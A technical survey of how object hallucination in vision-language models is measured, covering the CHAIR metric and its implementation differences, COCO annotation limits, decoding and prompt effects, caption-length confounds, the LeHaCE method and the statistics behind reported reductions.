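# Measuring object hallucination in vision-language models: metrics, validity and the statistics of reported reductions

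## What object hallucination is and what a score of it contains

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text, such as a caption for a photograph or an answer to a question about it. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, an alignment module converts them into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The answer is usually fluent, even when it doesn't match the image.

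Object hallucination means naming or affirming an object that is not in the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) includes a photograph of a woman on the phone, which one captioning model described as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", although there is no bench. A model that answers "yes" when asked "Is there a bench in the image?" about the same photograph makes the same mistake. Researchers mostly score captions with a metric called CHAIR, which counts hallucinated objects in free text, and yes-or-no answers with a test called POPE, which has equal numbers of questions about present and absent objects.

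The word "hallucination" came to this field partly from research on text generation. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives its standard meaning there as output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source the model received. A caption's source is the image, so a caption that mentions a bench is wrong if the image doesn't show one, even if a real bench stood just outside the frame.

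### Neighbouring errors

Captions of the same photograph can have other errors. A caption that calls the woman's black phone red has the right object but the wrong attribute. A caption that puts the phone on the ground beside her, when she is holding it to her ear, has the right objects but the wrong relation between them. A caption that mentions the woman but not the phone has an omission.

Papers classify these errors differently. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "object hallucination" as the umbrella term for invented objects, wrong attributes and wrong relations, and classes wrong counts as attribute errors. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) instead places the number and location of objects at the object level. The narrow sense used here is close to that of *HalLoc* (2025), a dataset that marks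 hallucinations word by word and labels only the word for the non-existent object as an object hallucination, not what the caption adds about that object.

A misnamed object also falls under the narrow definition, because a model that calls a cat a dog has named a dog that isn't in the picture. *Hal-Eval* (2024) separates misnamed objects from invented ones, which matters when looking for causes. Rohrbach and colleagues suspected two main causes, visual misclassification and over-reliance on which words usually go together. In their example of the second, a model wrongly mentioned a fork when describing a plate of broccoli. Their image-only model did not predict a fork, but their text-only model ranked "fork" first as the next word.

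Most hallucination scores don't count omissions, which is defensible because a caption is a summary and isn't expected to list everything in the scene. Rohrbach and colleagues also cite evidence that human judges care more about correctness than detail, although visually impaired readers vary in which they prefer. But when omissions don't count, a model can improve its score by saying less. A hallucination score therefore needs to be reported with a measure of coverage, such as object recall, the share of annotated objects in the image that the caption mentions.

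### COCO and its 80 classes

Most of these tests use COCO (Common Objects in Context), a dataset introduced in *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014). It contains 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes, labelled by paid crowd workers. Eight workers looked at each photograph. A category went on the photograph's list if any of them marked it, and later stages removed false marks. Other workers then traced the outlines of individual objects. An average photograph contains 3.5 categories and 7.7 objects, and comes with five captions written by people.

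The categories are everyday names for things with clear boundaries, such as "dog" rather than "mammal" or "German shepherd". Lin and colleagues deliberately left out sky, street and grass. They chose 91 categories but released outlines for only 80 in 2014, and CHAIR and much later work used those 80 as their object list. Of the other 11, they dropped hats, shoes and eyeglasses because there were too many to outline; mirrors, windows, doors and street signs because they were too ambiguous; plates and desks because they were too easy to confuse with bowls and dining tables; and blenders and hair brushes because they were too rare.

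Bai and colleagues illustrate hallucination with a description that invents some benches, a fence and some clouds. Only the benches belong to a COCO class, so a scorer restricted to COCO's 80 classes would find one invented kind of object where a human reader would find three. A hallucination rate of zero on COCO means that the model invented nothing from those classes. Even for listed classes, seven of the dataset's creators often disagreed about whether an object was present when they labelled images as experts.

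### The parts of a measurement

Any hallucination score depends on six choices: the images, the prompt, the decoding rule, the method for extracting objects from the text, the ground truth and the aggregate score. A mistake in any of them can shift the result as much as a real change in the model.

A model hallucinates less on images that resemble its training data. Rohrbach and colleagues trained and tested a captioning system called TopDown on a split of COCO in which the object pairs in the test captions never occurred in the training captions. On this split, 11.3% of its captions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 8.4% on the ordinary split.

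The prompt can matter far more than that. Li and colleagues asked LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, for "a short caption" of each image and then for "a brief description". The share of captions with a hallucinated object was 32.7% with the first prompt and 62.7% with the second. These scores are from 2023 and aren't evidence about current models, but a comparison still needs to use the same prompt for the baseline (the unchanged model) and the intervention (the same model after the change under test). Otherwise, the effect of the change can't be separated from the effect of the prompt.

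At each step the language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the decoding rule determines how those probabilities are used to choose the text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same model, image and prompt give the same text every time, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Sampled decoding draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so two captions of the woman on the phone may differ, one with a bench and one without. Beam search keeps several partial captions at each step and finally picks the most probable. Rohrbach and colleagues found that one of their models hallucinated in 10.8% of captions with a beam of one, which amounts to greedy decoding, and that the same model did so in 12.2% with a beam of five. A study that uses one decoding rule for its baseline and another for its intervention therefore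 measures the combined effect of the intervention and the change of rule.

Extraction turns a caption into a list of objects. The program has to map "player" to the class "person", and must not find a dog in "hot dog". If a synonym is missing from the program's vocabulary, it can miss an invented object. A false match can add a hallucination that the model never produced. Yes-or-no answers largely avoid these errors.

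A score also depends on the ground truth, the record of what the image contains. If the record omits an object, a correct mention of that object counts as a hallucination and raises the score. Rohrbach and colleagues combined COCO's object labels with the objects named in its human captions, because either source alone gave higher rates that they considered practically incorrect. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) notes that an annotator may distinguish an object that is absent from one that is merely not visible. A score based on yes-or-no judgments cannot record this distinction.

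The last step is to compute an aggregate score, which can count either captions or object mentions. The bench caption mentions three objects (person, phone, bench), one of which is invented, so its hallucination rate is 100% by captions and 33% by object mentions. CHAIR has a version for each, CHAIRs for captions and CHAIRi for mentions, so one paper's CHAIRs and another's CHAIRi measure different quantities.

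### Interventions on a model's internals

Many recent claims of reduced hallucination come from mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes as the study of how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. In this field, an intervention changes only selected components inside the model. A component may be a whole layer or a single attention head, which controls how much each input position contributes to the computation at the current position. A component's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given input.

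The crudest intervention is ablation, which switches a component off, usually by replacing its activations with zeros or with their average. *Where Hallucinations Live* (2026) reports that ablating one early layer improved the POPE score of the model VILA-U by 4.23 points. The same ablation did not help LLaVA-1.6 and severely degraded Qwen2.5-VL.

Scaling is gentler. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, multiply a component's output by a factor of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, where 0 amounts to switching it off. To find the components worth scaling, they first run the model on an intact image. They run it again with enough noise on the visual input to bring accuracy down to chance, and then restore one component at a time to its value from the clean run. This is activation patching. The component's indirect effect is

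$$\mathrm{IE} = \Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for the incorrect one. A large positive value means that the component carries much of the visual information the answer depends on. Components whose effect was larger when the model hallucinated than when it answered correctly became the targets for scaling.

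Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations or removes one. The results are sensitive to the steering strength. In *Revis* (2026), CHAIRs was 25.0% at the best strength and rose again to 29.0% at a higher strength.

Some studies locate a problem by intervening on the model, then train a fix in the same place. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, ranked the 1,024 attention heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B by how far their attention to the image dropped around hallucinated words. They ablated candidates one by one, measured how the probability of the hallucinated words changed, and kept 32 heads. They trained a small adapter, an add-on to the model's weights, on those heads alone. They then added a controller that makes object words less likely whenever the 32 heads attend weakly to the image.

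Sandhu and colleagues give two practical reasons why such papers use object hallucination as their outcome. Researchers can trace the behaviour to particular components, and they can check it against annotations. Liu and colleagues prefer questions about whether an object exists, because the correct answer is a plain yes or no and these questions avoid many complications of attributes and relations. Both choices rest on a causal argument, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) puts in general form. If an internal feature causes a behaviour, changing the feature should change the behaviour predictably. A fall in hallucinated benches after someone alters the attention is better evidence of a cause than a correlation between weak attention and hallucinated benches, which proves little.

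This evidence is still limited. The same work warns that steering may suppress visible symptoms without changing the underlying computation. Because almost any damage to a model changes its output, Huang recommends comparing a steering direction with random directions of the same magnitude. Sandhu and colleagues report that their treated model writes captions about half as long as before.

### The vocabulary of a reported reduction

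The study by Sandhu and colleagues can also illustrate the statistical terms. They had the baseline and the treated model describe the same 400 COCO photographs with the same prompt. The baseline hallucinated in 148 captions (37.0%) and the treated model in 92 (23.0%).

The fall is 14.0 percentage points, the difference between the two rates. The relative reduction divides that fall by the baseline rate, which gives 14.0 / 37.0 = 37.8%. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds more impressive and leaves out the starting point. A fall from 10.0% to 6.2% is also a relative reduction of 38%, yet it removes hallucination from fewer than 4 captions in 100. Liu and colleagues report a reduction of "up to 76%". The models they examined had hallucination rates between 12.6% and 15.9% on the questions used for the diagnosis, and a 76% reduction from rates of that size is about 10 to 12 points.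 "Up to" also means that 76% is the best of several results.

The standard deviation describes the spread of individual results. If each baseline caption is scored 1 when it contains a hallucinated object and 0 when it does not, the mean is 0.37 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, or 48 points. The standard deviation is this large because every caption's score is well away from the mean. The standard error describes the uncertainty of the mean. For independent images, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of images, here 0.48 / 20, or about 2.4 points. More images shrink the standard error but barely change the standard deviation.

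A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that, over many repetitions of the study, would capture the true value 95% of the time. For the fall of 14.0 points, Sandhu and colleagues give an interval from 9.0 to 19.0, which is the first place to look for how large the effect might be. The 95% describes the procedure. It does not mean that the true fall has a 95% chance of lying between 9.0 and 19.0, although that is a common misreading.

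The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large if the intervention had no effect. For the fall in CHAIRs it was 0.0001, or about once in 10,000 tries. It is neither the probability that the intervention is useless nor a measure of the size of its effect. A large p-value does not prove that the intervention had no effect. When Sandhu and colleagues used the controller without the adapter, CHAIRi fell by 1.5 points with a p-value of 0.21. The confidence interval ran from a fall of 3.9 points to a rise of 0.8, so the data are compatible with both a useful effect and no effect.

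The last term is the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. In sampled decoding, it determines which words the model draws. It can also determine which photographs enter the test, the order in which an adapter sees its training examples, or which heads go into a random control group. Greedy decoding involves no random draws, so five greedy runs that differ only in their decoding seed give nearly identical scores, with a standard deviation close to zero even if the test contains few photographs.

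Papers often reduce all this to a single "±" after the hallucination rate. The symbol may mean the standard deviation over captions, the standard error over images or the standard deviation over seeds. For the baseline in this example, the standard deviation over captions is twenty times the standard error over images, and the standard deviation over seeds cannot be calculated from either.

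## Scoring captions with CHAIR

CHAIR stands for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. Rohrbach and colleagues designed it for captioning systems that wrote one sentence of about nine words per photograph. Researchers now run it on descriptions roughly ten times as long.

### From a caption to a count

The algorithm has six steps:

1. Split the caption into words (tokenize).
2. Put each word into the singular, so that "players" becomes "player".
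3. Look up each word in a list of synonyms for the 80 COCO classes. "Player" becomes "person".
4. Treat two-word names as units. "Hot dog" is a class of its own, and the program must not record a dog as well.
5. List the classes that are in the photograph. These are the classes that COCO's annotators outlined, plus any class that steps 1 to 4 find in the photograph's human captions.
6. Mark every mention whose class is missing from that list as hallucinated, and count.

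The program records a person, a hot dog and a dining table from the caption "Two players eat hot dogs at a table". It ignores "two", so CHAIR still counts the caption as correct if the photograph shows only one player.

The score depends heavily on the synonym list. Rohrbach and colleagues adapted it from an earlier captioning system and published it with their code, one line per class. The line for "person" has dozens of words, including "skier", "bride" and "thief", but the line for "cup" has only "cup", so CHAIR misses an invented mug. It also misses an invented plant unless the caption says "potted plant" or "houseplant". Other lines are so broad that "goat" counts as a sheep, "bagel" as a donut, "computer" as a laptop and "desk" as a dining table. Without an extra rule, a word list also confuses the colour in "an orange cat" with the fruit. For this reason, Petryk, Chan and colleagues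 (2024) proposed a metric without a fixed vocabulary.

The broad lines are one reason step 5 needs two sources. The paper gives the example of the dining table. COCO's annotators outlined dining tables, but people also say "table" when they mean a coffee table or a side table, and the synonym list turns all of these into "dining table". If the outlines were the only ground truth, CHAIR would count a correct mention of a coffee table as a hallucinated dining table. If one of the human captions says "table", "dining table" is added to the ground truth and the mention counts as correct.

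Human captions aren't enough by themselves either, because people leave out much of what they see. Someone describing a birthday party may not mention the chairs, and a model that did would then be marked wrong. The combined list is lenient in one respect, since "dining table" can now count as correct for a photograph with only a coffee table. Rohrbach and colleagues tell users to run the program with both the outlines and the human captions, so CHAIR in its original form needs images that have both.

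### Two formulas and three captions

The two scores are

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

Here are three made-up captions, with the objects that their photographs don't contain:

| Caption | Object mentions | Hallucinated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
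| A man at a table with a laptop and a cup | 4 | 1 (cup) | 25.0% |
| A dog catches a frisbee | 2 | 0 | 0.0% |
| A kitchen with a stove, a sink, a refrigerator, a microwave, a bowl and a knife | 6 | 2 (microwave, knife) | 33.3% |

CHAIRs is 2 / 3 = 66.7%. CHAIRi pools the object mentions from all captions before dividing, which gives 3 / 12 = 25.0%. Averaging the three captions' separate ratios instead gives 19.4%. Papers use the name CHAIRi for both calculations.

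Pooling gives every mention the same weight, so the kitchen caption counts three times as much as the dog caption. Averaging gives every caption the same weight. If caption $j$ has $n_j$ object mentions, of which a share $r_j$ is hallucinated, the two versions are related by

$$\frac{\sum_j n_j r_j}{\sum_j n_j} = \bar r + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n, r)}{\bar n},$$

where the bars are averages over captions and the covariance is positive if captions with more mentions also tend to have higher ratios. In the example the average number of mentions is 4 and the covariance is 0.222, so the pooled score is 5.6 percentage points higher. An intervention that mostly trims long captions can therefore change the gap between the two versions.

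The reported reduction also depends on the version of CHAIRi. Suppose an intervention removes the microwave from the kitchen caption and changes nothing else. Pooled CHAIRi falls from 25.0% to 2 / 11, or 18.2%, a relative reduction of 27%. The averaged version falls from 19.4% to 15.0%, a relative reduction of 23%. CHAIRs doesn't change, because the caption still mentions a knife that isn't in the image.

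Captions that mention no COCO object can also make scores differ. If a fourth caption reads "Sunset over the mountains", CHAIRs drops to 50%, while pooled CHAIRi stays at 25.0%. The fourth caption's ratio is 0 / 0. A program that treats this as zero gets an average per-caption ratio of 14.6%, while one that skips the caption still gets 19.4%.

### What the 2018 paper found

Rohrbach and colleagues scored captioning systems on a standard COCO test set. Depending on the system, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions contained a hallucinated object, and CHAIRi ranged from 5.4% to 12.9%. These systems are long out of date, but one result still matters when tuning a model on a general quality score.

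The usual such score was CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption resembles the human captions of the same photograph. Rohrbach and colleagues compared five systems after ordinary training and after reinforcement learning that rewarded a high CIDEr score directly:

| System | CIDEr, ordinary training | CIDEr, trained on CIDEr | CHAIRs, ordinary training | CHAIRs, trained on CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
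| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

CIDEr rose for all five. CHAIRs also rose for three of them, most for TopDown, and fell only for FC. CHAIRi rose for four. The paper's tentative explanation is that CIDEr doesn't penalize an invented object enough. In the example of the woman on the phone, the caption with the invented bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, while a correct caption without it scored only 0.54. CIDEr correlated only weakly with the absence of hallucination, at between 0.19 and 0.26 across the captions of three systems.

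The dining table was the most frequently hallucinated object for every system but one, often after the words "sitting" or "top". Some of these tables may have been in the images but missing from both the outlines and the human captions, though the systems' tendency to write "sitting at a table" is probably the larger cause.

Hallucinated mentions in one caption also depend on each other. Rohrbach and colleagues reran TopDown while blocking it from naming COCO objects absent from the image, then compared the new captions with the originals. The words after a hallucinated object differed 47.3% of the time. For example, a hallucinated cat could lead to a hallucinated chair. One early mistake can therefore add several mentions to CHAIRi, while CHAIRs counts the caption once.

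### How implementations differ

Papers that report CHAIR today usually describe it in a paragraph or an appendix, and their descriptions differ. The table below compares the original description with those in four recent papers, *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2025), *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Sun, Atarashi and colleagues, 2025), *Not Blind but Silenced* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *CausalLens* (2026, in the supplement).

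| Description | Test images | Prompt | Ground truth | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rohrbach and colleagues | 5,000 | None needed | Outlines and human captions | Pooled |
| Zhou and colleagues | 500, random | Not given | A "label set", source not given | Pooled |
| Sun and colleagues | 500, random | "Describe the image in detail." | Outlines | Pooled formula, but "each caption" in the text |
| Xiao and colleagues | Not given | "Please help me describe the image in detail." | Object annotations, type not given | Pooled |
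| *CausalLens* | 5,000 | "Please describe this image in detail" | Outlines | Average of the captions' ratios |

*CausalLens* defines CHAIRi as the average of the per-caption ratios, which was 19.4% in the example above. This may be a mistake, and it would be an easy one to make, because the code by Rohrbach and colleagues also stores a CHAIRi for each caption, which they needed for a comparison with human ratings. Sun and colleagues describe a ratio within each caption but print the pooled formula, so a reader can't tell which one they computed.

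Sun and colleagues and *CausalLens* mention only the object outlines as ground truth. If they used only the outlines, the coffee-table problem returns and hallucination rates should be higher. Yet the baseline rate in Sun and colleagues is no higher than in the other papers. Sun and colleagues may have run the original program, which also uses the human captions, and left the captions out of their description, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell.

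**Vocabulary.** *CausalLens* finds objects using synonyms from WordNet, a large database of English word meanings, instead of the hand-made list. The effect on the score depends on how the program uses WordNet. A skier is a kind of person, not a synonym of "person", so a program that accepts only strict synonyms would miss every correct mention of a skier. This would shrink the denominator of CHAIRi and raise the score, even with the same captions.

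**Repeated mentions.** Rohrbach and colleagues call CHAIRi the fraction of "object instances" that are hallucinated, which suggests that every mention counts, but their formula uses set notation, and a set contains each element only once. The difference hardly mattered for nine-word captions, but it does for long descriptions. Sun and colleagues print LLaVA-1.5-7B's description of some men playing a video game. It mentions people twice ("men" and "players"), chairs twice, and remotes, a dining table, a couch, a TV and books once each, for a total of nine mentions of seven classes. If only the chairs were invented, CHAIRi for this caption would be 2 / 9 (22.2%) with every mention counted and 1 / 7 (14.3%) with every class counted once. If only the couch were invented, counting every mention would instead give the lower score, 1 / 9 (11.1%) against 1 / 7. CHAIRs is the same under both methods.

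The "s" in CHAIRs stands for "sentence", because in 2018 captions were single sentences. Zhou and colleagues keep the word in their formula, while Xiao and colleagues replace it with "captions", which makes more sense for a paragraph. Taking "sentence" literally and scoring each sentence of a long description separately would give a much lower rate.

With a true rate near 48%, the standard error of CHAIRs is about 2.2 points for 500 images and 0.7 points for 5,000. Scores from two papers that each sample their own 500 images can therefore differ by several points even if everything else is identical.

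**Decoding.** For the baseline LLaVA-1.5-7B with ordinary training, Zhou and colleagues report CHAIRs of 48.6% with greedy decoding and 53.4% with a beam of five. This 4.8-point difference is at least twice the improvement from their new training method, which was 2.4 points with greedy decoding and 2.0 with beam search. (Their text gives "2.2%", which matches the average of the two in percentage points.) A larger beam doesn't always raise the rate. In 2018 a beam of five gave lower rates than smaller beams for all systems with ordinary training. TopDown has two rates in the same paper, and the file names in the code show that 8.4% comes from a beam of five and 10.8% from a beam of one.

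Zhou et al., Sun et al. and Xiao et al. all limit captions to 512 new tokens. Sun et al. found that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote 88.9 words on average, so a limit of 512 tokens would rarely cut a description off, whereas a limit of 64 would cut the average one short. Hallucinations tend to come late in a caption, so a low limit removes the part with most of them.

### Which scores can be compared

LLaVA-1.5-7B is too old to tell us about current models, but many papers use it as a baseline, so comparing its scores across papers is a way to check their methods. With greedy decoding, its CHAIRs and CHAIRi are 48.6% and 13.4% in Zhou and colleagues, 48.3% and 14.1% in Xiao and colleagues, and 47.2% and 13.6% in Sun and colleagues. The differences are small enough to come from the choice of images. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the three groups ran the same program, since two departures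 from the original can cancel out. The model may not be exactly the same either, because Zhou and colleagues trained their own baseline from the published recipe.

In the attention-head study discussed earlier, Sandhu and colleagues reported 37.0% for the same kind of baseline on 400 photographs. That is 11.6 points below the 48.6% that Zhou and colleagues reported, and the standard error of the difference is about 3.3 points. The choice of photographs is unlikely to explain a difference that large, so the prompt, the token limit or some other part of the method probably differed. Comparing the treated model of Sandhu and colleagues with the baseline of Zhou and colleagues would add those 11.6 points to the treatment's apparent effect.

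Comparisons with the 2018 systems fail for a similar reason. CHAIRs for LLaVA-1.5-7B is almost three times that of the worst 2018 system, while its CHAIRi is only about one point higher. The newer model's captions are far longer, so each has more chances to contain at least one error.

Such differences don't always affect all methods in a paper equally, so they can change the ranking. VCD is a decoding method that contrasts the model's predictions for the intact image with its predictions for a distorted copy. Sun and colleagues report that it raised CHAIRs for LLaVA-1.5-7B from 47.2% to 53.8%, while Xiao and colleagues report that it lowered the rate for the same model from 48.3% to 45.5%. Differences in VCD's settings, the prompt or the images could explain the disagreement.

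OPERA, another decoding method tested in both papers, lowered the rate to 44.6% in one and 44.1% in the other. But OPERA works within beam search, and both papers compare it with a greedy baseline. If beam search alone raises the rate for this model, as Zhou and colleagues found, the comparison understates how much OPERA itself lowers it.

Anyone who has the captions from two studies of COCO photographs can rescore them with one program, which removes differences in vocabulary, ground truth, averaging and how repeated mentions are counted. Differences in the images, prompt, decoding rule or token limit affect the captions themselves, so removing those differences requires generating new captions.

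Rohrbach and colleagues released the captions behind their 2018 results. Their original scripts are written for Python 2, so many people will prefer a rewrite such as *CHAIR*, a standalone Python 3 version that adds object recall. Its developer states that the calculation is unchanged. Researchers can test that claim before scoring any new model by running the rewrite on the 2018 captions and comparing the result with the published 8.4% for TopDown.

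## Separating hallucination from caption length and caution

A model can lower its CHAIR scores without recognising objects any better. It can write shorter captions, or write captions of the same length that name only its highest-confidence objects.

### Why longer captions score worse

Suppose each object mention is wrong with probability $q$, independently of the others. A caption with $n$ mentions then contains at least one error with probability

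$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ is 6%, CHAIRs is 17% for captions with 3 mentions and 39% for captions with 8. CHAIRi is 6% in both cases, because the model is equally reliable at each mention. An intervention that cut captions from 8 mentions to 3 would therefore reduce CHAIRs by a relative 57% without improving accuracy.

Real errors cluster instead of occurring independently, and captions vary in length, so the formula overstates the size of the effect for LLaVA-1.5-7B, though the direction is the same. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) gives figures for this model that imply 7 to 9 object mentions per caption, with 14.4% of mentions hallucinated. With these figures, the formula would put CHAIRs at about 70% or more, but the studies compared earlier measured 47% to 49%.

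CHAIRi can also rise with length, because later mentions tend to be less grounded in the image. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, recorded each object's relative position in a caption and found that hallucinated objects became more frequent towards the end. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, found that models mention smaller objects as a caption goes on, and these are presumably harder to recognise. Early errors also seem to cause later ones. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025), removing hallucinated objects from the second sentence made them less likely in later sentences.

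Zheng and colleagues doubt that caption length itself causes hallucination. In one test, they cropped images to a central square with about a third of the original area. In another, they added two sentences of description to the prompt and asked the model for other details. Hallucinations appeared earlier in the caption in both tests. They suggest that the model runs out of things it recognises but keeps generating text. This is plausible, although an earlier position doesn't show that the total number of hallucinations rose.

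Part of the rise is also measurement error. Feng and colleagues manually checked the hallucinations that CHAIR flagged in LLaVA-1.5's captions of 500 COCO images, and judged over 55% of these flags unjustified. Some captions mentioned a seat for passengers or stated that there were no cars, and CHAIR counted the passenger or car as a hallucinated object. Others named small objects that the human captions had left out. Both problems are more likely in detailed captions.

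### The 2018 finding and the effect of prompts

Rohrbach and colleagues found "no obvious correlation" between average caption length and hallucination rate. Their captions averaged nine words, so length varied little. They also compared different models, and differences in model quality can easily hide an effect of length. Even so, the hallucinated objects came late in the captions, on average at the sixth word.

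Changing the prompt for one model gives a better test. Li and colleagues did this with five models, using the requests for "a short caption" and "a brief description" mentioned earlier. The first number in each cell is for "short" and the second for "brief":

| Model | Words | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 35.8 → 98.5 | 25.4% → 76.8% | 14.8% → 30.2% |
| LLaVA | 64.3 → 90.7 | 32.7% → 62.7% | 10.5% → 18.8% |
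| MultiModal-GPT | 11.6 → 45.7 | 15.0% → 36.2% | 11.1% → 18.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.7 → 116.2 | 9.5% → 31.5% | 6.7% → 9.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 8.5 → 7.5 | 3.7% → 3.4% | 2.6% → 2.5% |

CHAIRs more than doubled for three models between two prompts that most people would treat as synonyms, one using "short" and the other "brief". InstructBLIP's captions were about the same length with both prompts, and its scores hardly changed. The prompt also changes the ranking, since LLaVA has a lower CHAIRi than MultiModal-GPT with "short" and a higher one with "brief". Length doesn't explain all the differences, because MiniGPT-4 wrote the longest descriptions but had half LLaVA's CHAIRs.

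### LeHaCE: comparing models at one length

Averaging over several prompts doesn't remove the effect of description length, because one set of prompts may produce much longer descriptions than another. *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed LeHaCE, a method that estimates each model's hallucination rate at a chosen length.

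One study gave 12 models 25 different instructions to describe an image and ran each instruction on 256 COCO images. The instructions had a large and unpredictable effect on length. One model averaged 20 words with one instruction and 101 with another, and a single instruction produced 11 words from one model and 97 from another. Within each model, CHAIR scores rose almost linearly with average caption length across the 25 instructions. Correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.99 for CHAIRi and were above 0.9 for CHAIRs in every model.

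Wei and colleagues conclude that instructions affect hallucination only indirectly, through the length of the description. If that is right, two instructions that produce equally long descriptions should give about the same score, whatever their wording. The evidence fits this well for CHAIRs. It is weaker for CHAIRi in some models, and for Gemini-Pro-Vision length accounts for only 57% of the variation between instructions. The plots also can't separate the effect of length from the effects of the number and size of the objects mentioned, because an instruction that asks for more detail produces a longer description that also mentions more objects and smaller ones.

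The length-hallucination curve is an ordinary least-squares line through these points. If instruction $i$ gives average length $\ell_i$ and hallucination rate $h_i$, and bars mark averages over the instructions, the line is

$$\text{LHC}(\ell)=\alpha+\beta\ell,\qquad \beta=\frac{\sum_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sum_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)^2},\qquad \alpha=\bar h-\beta\bar\ell.$$

The LeHaCE score at 40 words is the height of the line at 40 words. The slope $\beta$ is a second score, the number of percentage points that each extra word adds. These are the CHAIRs results for four of the models on COCO:

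| Model | 20 words | 40 words | 60 words | 80 words | Slope (points per word) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 5.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% | 37.5% | 0.53 |
| Gemini-Pro-Vision | 8.0% | 12.6% | 17.2% | 21.8% | 0.23 |
| LLaVA | 14.5% | 20.3% | 26.1% | 32.0% | 0.29 |
| Otter | 15.3% | 29.9% | 44.5% | 59.0% | 0.73 |

InstructBLIP is the best of the 12 models for 20-word captions but falls behind LLaVA at 80 words, and their lines cross at about 57 words. Tests with short and long captions would therefore rank these two models differently, and both rankings would be correct. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) also found that InstructBLIP did well on short captions but hallucinated about ten times as much on long ones.

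To test stability, Wei and colleagues drew three non-overlapping sets of instructions at random and scored each model on each set. They divided the standard deviation of the three scores by their mean and repeated the procedure ten times. With five instructions per set, this relative spread in CHAIRs for LLaVA was 0.20 with plain averaging and 0.08 with LeHaCE. For mPLUG-Owl, it fell from 0.23 to 0.02. On COCO, LeHaCE gave more stable CHAIRs scores than plain averaging for all 12 models when each set had at least four instructions. With only three, it could be much less stable. The spread for LLaMA-Adapter-v2 rose from 0.32 with plain averaging to 0.80 with LeHaCE, because a slope can't be estimated reliably from three points with similar caption lengths.

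### The limits of LeHaCE

The method's most obvious limit is the number of prompts it requires. A study of an intervention would need at least four or five for the baseline and the same number for the intervention. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't work with a single instruction.

A straight line also can't hold at all caption lengths. InstructBLIP's line gives a negative rate below about 9 words, and CHAIRs can't exceed 100% however long the caption. Wei and colleagues tried quadratic and cubic curves and found them less stable. That is a good practical reason to prefer a line, but it doesn't show that the relationship is linear, because flexible curves fitted to a few points tend to be erratic. Some published scores are extrapolated beyond the data. Lynx has a score at 20 words, although its captions averaged at least 35 words with every instruction.

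The slope depends on the images as well as the model. Gemini-Pro-Vision's slope for CHAIRs was 0.23 on COCO, the lowest of the 12 models. On NoCaps, a captioning dataset that models don't usually train on, its slope was 0.60 and no longer the lowest. All 25 points for a model come from the same 256 images, so how closely they fit the line doesn't show how much the line would move with other images.

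The last limit matters most for interventions, because LeHaCE compares descriptions with the same number of words, and an intervention can change how many objects a model names in a description of that length.

### The same number of words, fewer objects

Here is a made-up example. Each of 100 photographs contains five annotated objects. The baseline names five different objects per caption. Its first three are wrong 5% of the time and its last two, which are small or half hidden, 20% of the time. The intervention makes the model leave out the last two and has no effect on the first three. Assuming independent errors, the expected results are:

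| | Baseline | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Objects named | 500 | 300 |
| Hallucinated | 55 | 15 |
| CHAIRi | 11.0% | 5.0% |
| CHAIRs | 45.1% | 14.3% |
| Object recall | 89.0% | 57.0% |
| F1 | 89.0% | 71.3% |

The relative reduction in CHAIRs is 68%, although the model recognises nothing better than before. If it fills the space with a sentence about the cheerful atmosphere, the word count won't reveal the change either. Object recall does, and *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) uses it alongside CHAIR. F1 combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of named objects that are really there:

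$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

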